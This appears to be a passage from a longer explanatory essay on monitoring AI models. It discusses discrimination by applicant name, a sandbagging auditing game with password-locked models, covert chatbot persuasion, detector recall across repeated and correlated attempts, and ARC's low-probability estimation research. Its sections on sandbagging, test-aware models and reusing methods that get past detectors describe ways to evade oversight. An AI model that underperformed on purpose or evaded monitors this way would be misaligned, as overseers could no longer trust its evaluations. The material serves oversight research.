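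The monitors that catch these cases mostly don't depend on the model's explanation being faithful. If a model writes "I'll change the test so that it passes" and then changes the test, an overseer has both a warning and an action to check. It matters much more that the test changed than that the sentence caused the change. Faithfulness becomes essential when the action looks innocent and the overseer has only the stated reason to judge it by.

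### How much general knowledge one explanation needs

The graph for one prompt relies on evidence from many other texts. The 30 million features come from training on a large body of text, and people label them by reading other texts in which they are active. The researchers tested the Texas step using features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The claim that the Texas features led to "Austin" is also partly a claim about what the model would have answered without them.

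Explaining one output still requires much less than understanding the whole model. A graph for a short prompt needs to include only the features active on that prompt, and doesn't have to show how they would combine on others. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features in general and found most of them hard to interpret, partly because features that never occur together can still have strong connections. They had more success when they looked only at addition. A developer can also train the features once and reuse them for many explanations, although each explanation takes work.

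However, a feature's label is still a claim about many inputs. In the addition study, the researchers at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding 6 and 9. They could correct this by testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a similar mistake about a feature that seems to detect such requests would be harder to find.

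Descriptions in words still require labels, because an overseer must first check the network that writes them on cases where the right description is known. The overseer can then use the network without understanding it, just as people use a translator for a language they don't speak. But the known cases are mostly ordinary, so a network that described them accurately could still be wrong about the first attempt at sabotage, when its description would matter most.

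## Misbehaviour that no single output shows

The methods described so far examine one output or the computation that produced it. Premise 2 holds only if this is enough evidence to decide whether the output is bad. But some misbehaviour consists of a difference between two outputs, or between what a model did and what it was able to do. An overseer who reads one output at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Harm can also build up from many outputs that nobody had a reason to stop, in which case premise 1 fails as well.

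### One application under two names

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide whom to interview. The model rejects an applicant because she has three years' experience and the job requires five. That reason is true and relevant, but the model may have selected another applicant with the same experience and a different name, and the rejection wouldn't show this.

The first section defined Bad as a set of input–output pairs. Discrimination by name doesn't fit that definition, because it involves two inputs, x and x′, that differ only in the name. The fault is that f(x) and f(x′) differ, even if each verdict is defensible. An overseer can check for this by running the model again on x′. This takes far less work than understanding the whole model, but the overseer has to think of changing the name.

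One such comparison can show that the name affected this verdict, but showing that the model generally favours one group takes many comparisons. In this invented example, the employer submits 1,000 applications twice, once under each of two names.

| | Name B: interview | Name B: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Name A: interview | 280 | 40 |
| Name A: reject | 20 | 660 |

Name A gets 320 interviews and name B gets 300. If neither name had an advantage, the 60 pairs with different verdicts would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Comparing 1,000 applicants called A with 1,000 different applicants called B would be much less informative, because the same gap of two percentage points would be no larger than the usual chance variation.

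Internal signals could help an overseer check a single application. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California, which changed its answer. An overseer could likewise replace the features for an applicant's name and see whether the decision changes. A probe that shows only that the model represents the applicant's likely sex or ethnic group would be less useful, because a model can represent something without using it. Changing the name still leaves other clues to the same group, such as a college or a club. The overseer could suppress the model's representation of the group itself, but would first have to study many applications to find it.

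### A wrong answer on purpose

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and a model that deliberately fails such a test, which is called sandbagging, could reach the public with too few safeguards. A wrong answer is sandbagging only if the model could have given the right one. An overseer can't tell that from the answer alone, though they may easily see that it is wrong.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could distinguish models that deliberately underperform, called sandbaggers, from honest ones. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, of which three were honest and two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that the sandbaggers could do better, the red team had to show that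 each scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The red team could also give models harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, to make honest ones look suspicious. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without the password.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real ones. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

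Methods that relied on the models' outputs failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. If the imitation were perfect, the answers would contain no evidence of sandbagging. Internal signals are more promising, because a model that works out the right answer and suppresses it is doing something that a weaker model can't. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But quirks such as double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team found their results hard to trust.

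Training worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question brought every sandbagger to its full ability. Demonstrations from other tests, on which the model had not been sandbagging, didn't have this effect. However, the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Sandbagging, like some backdoors, was easier to remove than to detect. The method also requires a correct answer. In the game a stronger model supplied it, but for the most capable model there may be no stronger one available.

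The study covered only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, so it gives no reliable error rates. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags to achieve some aim might be easier to catch because it has to plan, or harder because it resists the training.

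### Slight persuasion over eight weeks

A chatbot that mentions an argument against its user's opinion may be giving a balanced answer. If it does this every time the subject comes up, over many weeks, it may be trying to change the user's mind.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how well this works. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

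| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect may be even smaller than it looks. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would typically show a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations by chance alone, though adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce this. The large effect of the open conversation is consistent with other experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AI changed people's views by about five points more than the debaters and professional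 canvassers did. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. Velez and colleagues suggest one reason is that a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation.

This is fairly good news for an overseer, because the form of persuasion that worked is also the easier one to recognise in a single transcript. However, the experiment covered only one policy and one chatbot. An effect of one percentage point, if real, could also matter across a whole electorate, even though hardly any user would notice it.

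Paired comparisons could also expose covert persuasion. An overseer could pose as two users with opposite opinions, ask the chatbot the same question as each, and see whether it argues against both. Internal signals could help if the model represents an aim of changing the user's mind, since that aim might be detectable in every reply, however mild. But if training has only given the model a slight slant, there may be no such aim to find.

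A weak signal can become detectable over many replies. Suppose covert persuasion raises a probe's score by only a tenth of the normal variation between replies. That is too small to detect in one reply, but over 1,000 independent replies the average score would be about three standard errors too high. An overseer who kept the scores could then detect the persuasion, though only after the user had read most of the replies.

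### When one alarm is enough

Misbehaviour that a model repeats gives a detector more than one chance. If a detector has recall r and its misses are independent, n attempts all escape with probability

(1 − r)^n.

A detector with 30% recall would miss ten attempts in a row only 2.8% of the time. So a weak detector can be enough if reviewers can tell the first real alarm from the false ones and the developer then withdraws the model. But a model that keeps trying would succeed 2.3 times on average before that alarm. That may be acceptable if each success is a false spreadsheet entry that somebody can correct later.

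For irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, the important number is the chance that at least one attempt escapes, which is

1 − r^n.

If a detector catches 99% of misbehaving attempts, each independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts goes undetected is 99.996%, and about ten would be expected to. Reducing that chance to 1% would require the detector to catch about 99.999% of attempts.

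This calculation assumes that the attempts continue after the detector catches some of them, as they would if the overseer blocked each flagged output but left the model running. If the first alarm stopped all further attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeded would be only 1%, because the first one would have to escape detection. The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the detector. But a developer can't stop all further attempts after an alarm if those attempts come from thousands of unconnected users, or from copies of the model that somebody else controls.

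### When misses go together

The 2.8% figure holds only if the misses are independent. But a model that has found one way past a detector can use it again. Suppose the model picks one method at random and uses it for all ten attempts. The detector's average recall is 30% in each row of this table.

| How recall varies between methods | Chance that all ten attempts escape |
|---|---|
| 30% for every method | 2.8% |
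| 50% for half the methods, 10% for the other half | 17.5% |
| 100% for three methods in ten, 0% for the rest | 70% |

In the last row, the overseer is no more likely to catch at least one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt. Any variation of this kind makes it more likely that all the attempts go undetected, because the methods with low recall account for most of the cases in which nothing is caught. The usual test of a detector, which uses one attempt by each method, wouldn't reveal this because it gives a recall of 30% in every row.

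Correlation between attempts lowers the chance that at least one escapes detection. Suppose a detector always catches 99% of methods and never the other 1%. A model that picks one method at random and uses it for 1,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of getting any past the detector, although if one gets past, all 1,000 will. A model that tries a new method each time would soon find one that the detector misses.

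Different detectors can also miss the same cases. In the sandbagging game, imitating a weaker model defeated both transcript reading and prompts meant to draw out better answers, because both methods relied on the models' outputs. A second detector helps an overseer more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as activations or the effects of further training.

### Why a detector doesn't give a failure rate

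Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer may want to know how often it will fail. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The failure rate is

p = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Even a perfect C checks only the outputs it receives. The simplest way to estimate p is to run the model on many random inputs and count the failures. If N runs produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. For example, after a billion runs without a failure, p could still be about three in a billion.

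Such a small rate can matter because inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. A developer could test it with newspaper articles carrying false dates, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit and realise it is being tested. The failure might therefore almost never happen during testing, even though it would happen all the time in 2032.

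Low-probability estimation tries to estimate p without waiting for a failure. In Hilton's example, the developer doesn't know who will be president in 2032, so they could fill in the name and other unknown details in the test articles at random. Very few of these articles would convince the model, and the developer might never find one that did. But suppose three neurons each respond to one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An algorithm that found this structure in the weights could estimate how often all three would be active together, and the developer could train the model to reduce that estimate.

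ARC gives an example of how much work this could save. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together once in 10^18 cases, so sampling would need about that many runs to find one, whereas estimating the conditions separately takes about three million. Like the calculation for ten attempts, this estimate assumes independence. If the three conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely than estimated.

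### Estimates from the network's structure

A very simple network can be analysed without sampling. Suppose one neuron receives a random number z from the standard bell curve and returns ReLU(z). A formula gives its average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Sampling does worse on rare events. The chance that z exceeds 4 can be looked up in a table and is about one in 32,000, but 100 samples would almost certainly contain no such case.

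Larger networks need approximations. Hilton and a colleague first tried small language models with one to four layers. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model's most likely next token was a particular word, such as "tree". The true probabilities of these catastrophes were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

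The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. The second-best method split the model's internal numbers from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, so that n runs gave n² cases. Plain sampling was among the worst methods. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it would probably fail if the trigger were cryptographic or if the model could recognise every artificial example.

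ARC then turned to simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like those in the first section. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any input. It tracks the activations' averages, how much they vary, and how pairs of them vary together. More detailed versions also track how larger groups vary together.

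For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm can provably reach a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer, if n is large and the required error is small enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the better versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

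The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden plan to find. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. The algorithm also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about those questions from samples because nothing has selected them to deceive the developer, as training may have done with the model's weights.

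### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. According to its matching sampling principle, every kind of network has an estimator that can do this when given a short enough explanation of a particular network's structure. The estimator uses about as much computation as running the network on N random inputs, and its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with those N runs. The error is an average over a range of related questions, because the explanation could contain the answer to a single question. If the principle is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

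The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which means that it can't rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the 1s would adjust its estimate only for the 100 inputs it had checked, so if there were 2^100 possible inputs, the estimate would stay extremely close to 0. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but if a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

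If the principle holds, a suitable explanation exists, but a program would still have to find it while the model trained, as with anomaly detection. ARC hopes this would only about double the compute needed for training.

Nobody has proved or refuted the principle, and it isn't yet a precise mathematical statement because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC has found estimators that compete with sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has (*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026).

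ARC also tried to avoid the missing definition by proposing a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite. If so, researchers could have used this formal property to search for mechanistic estimators, with help from AI systems.

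An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts only queries. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) checked it in Lean and published it on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The counterexample also makes the main version, which is about computing time, very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling. The researchers describe the result as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it.

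Explaining what a network has learned is still the harder problem. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
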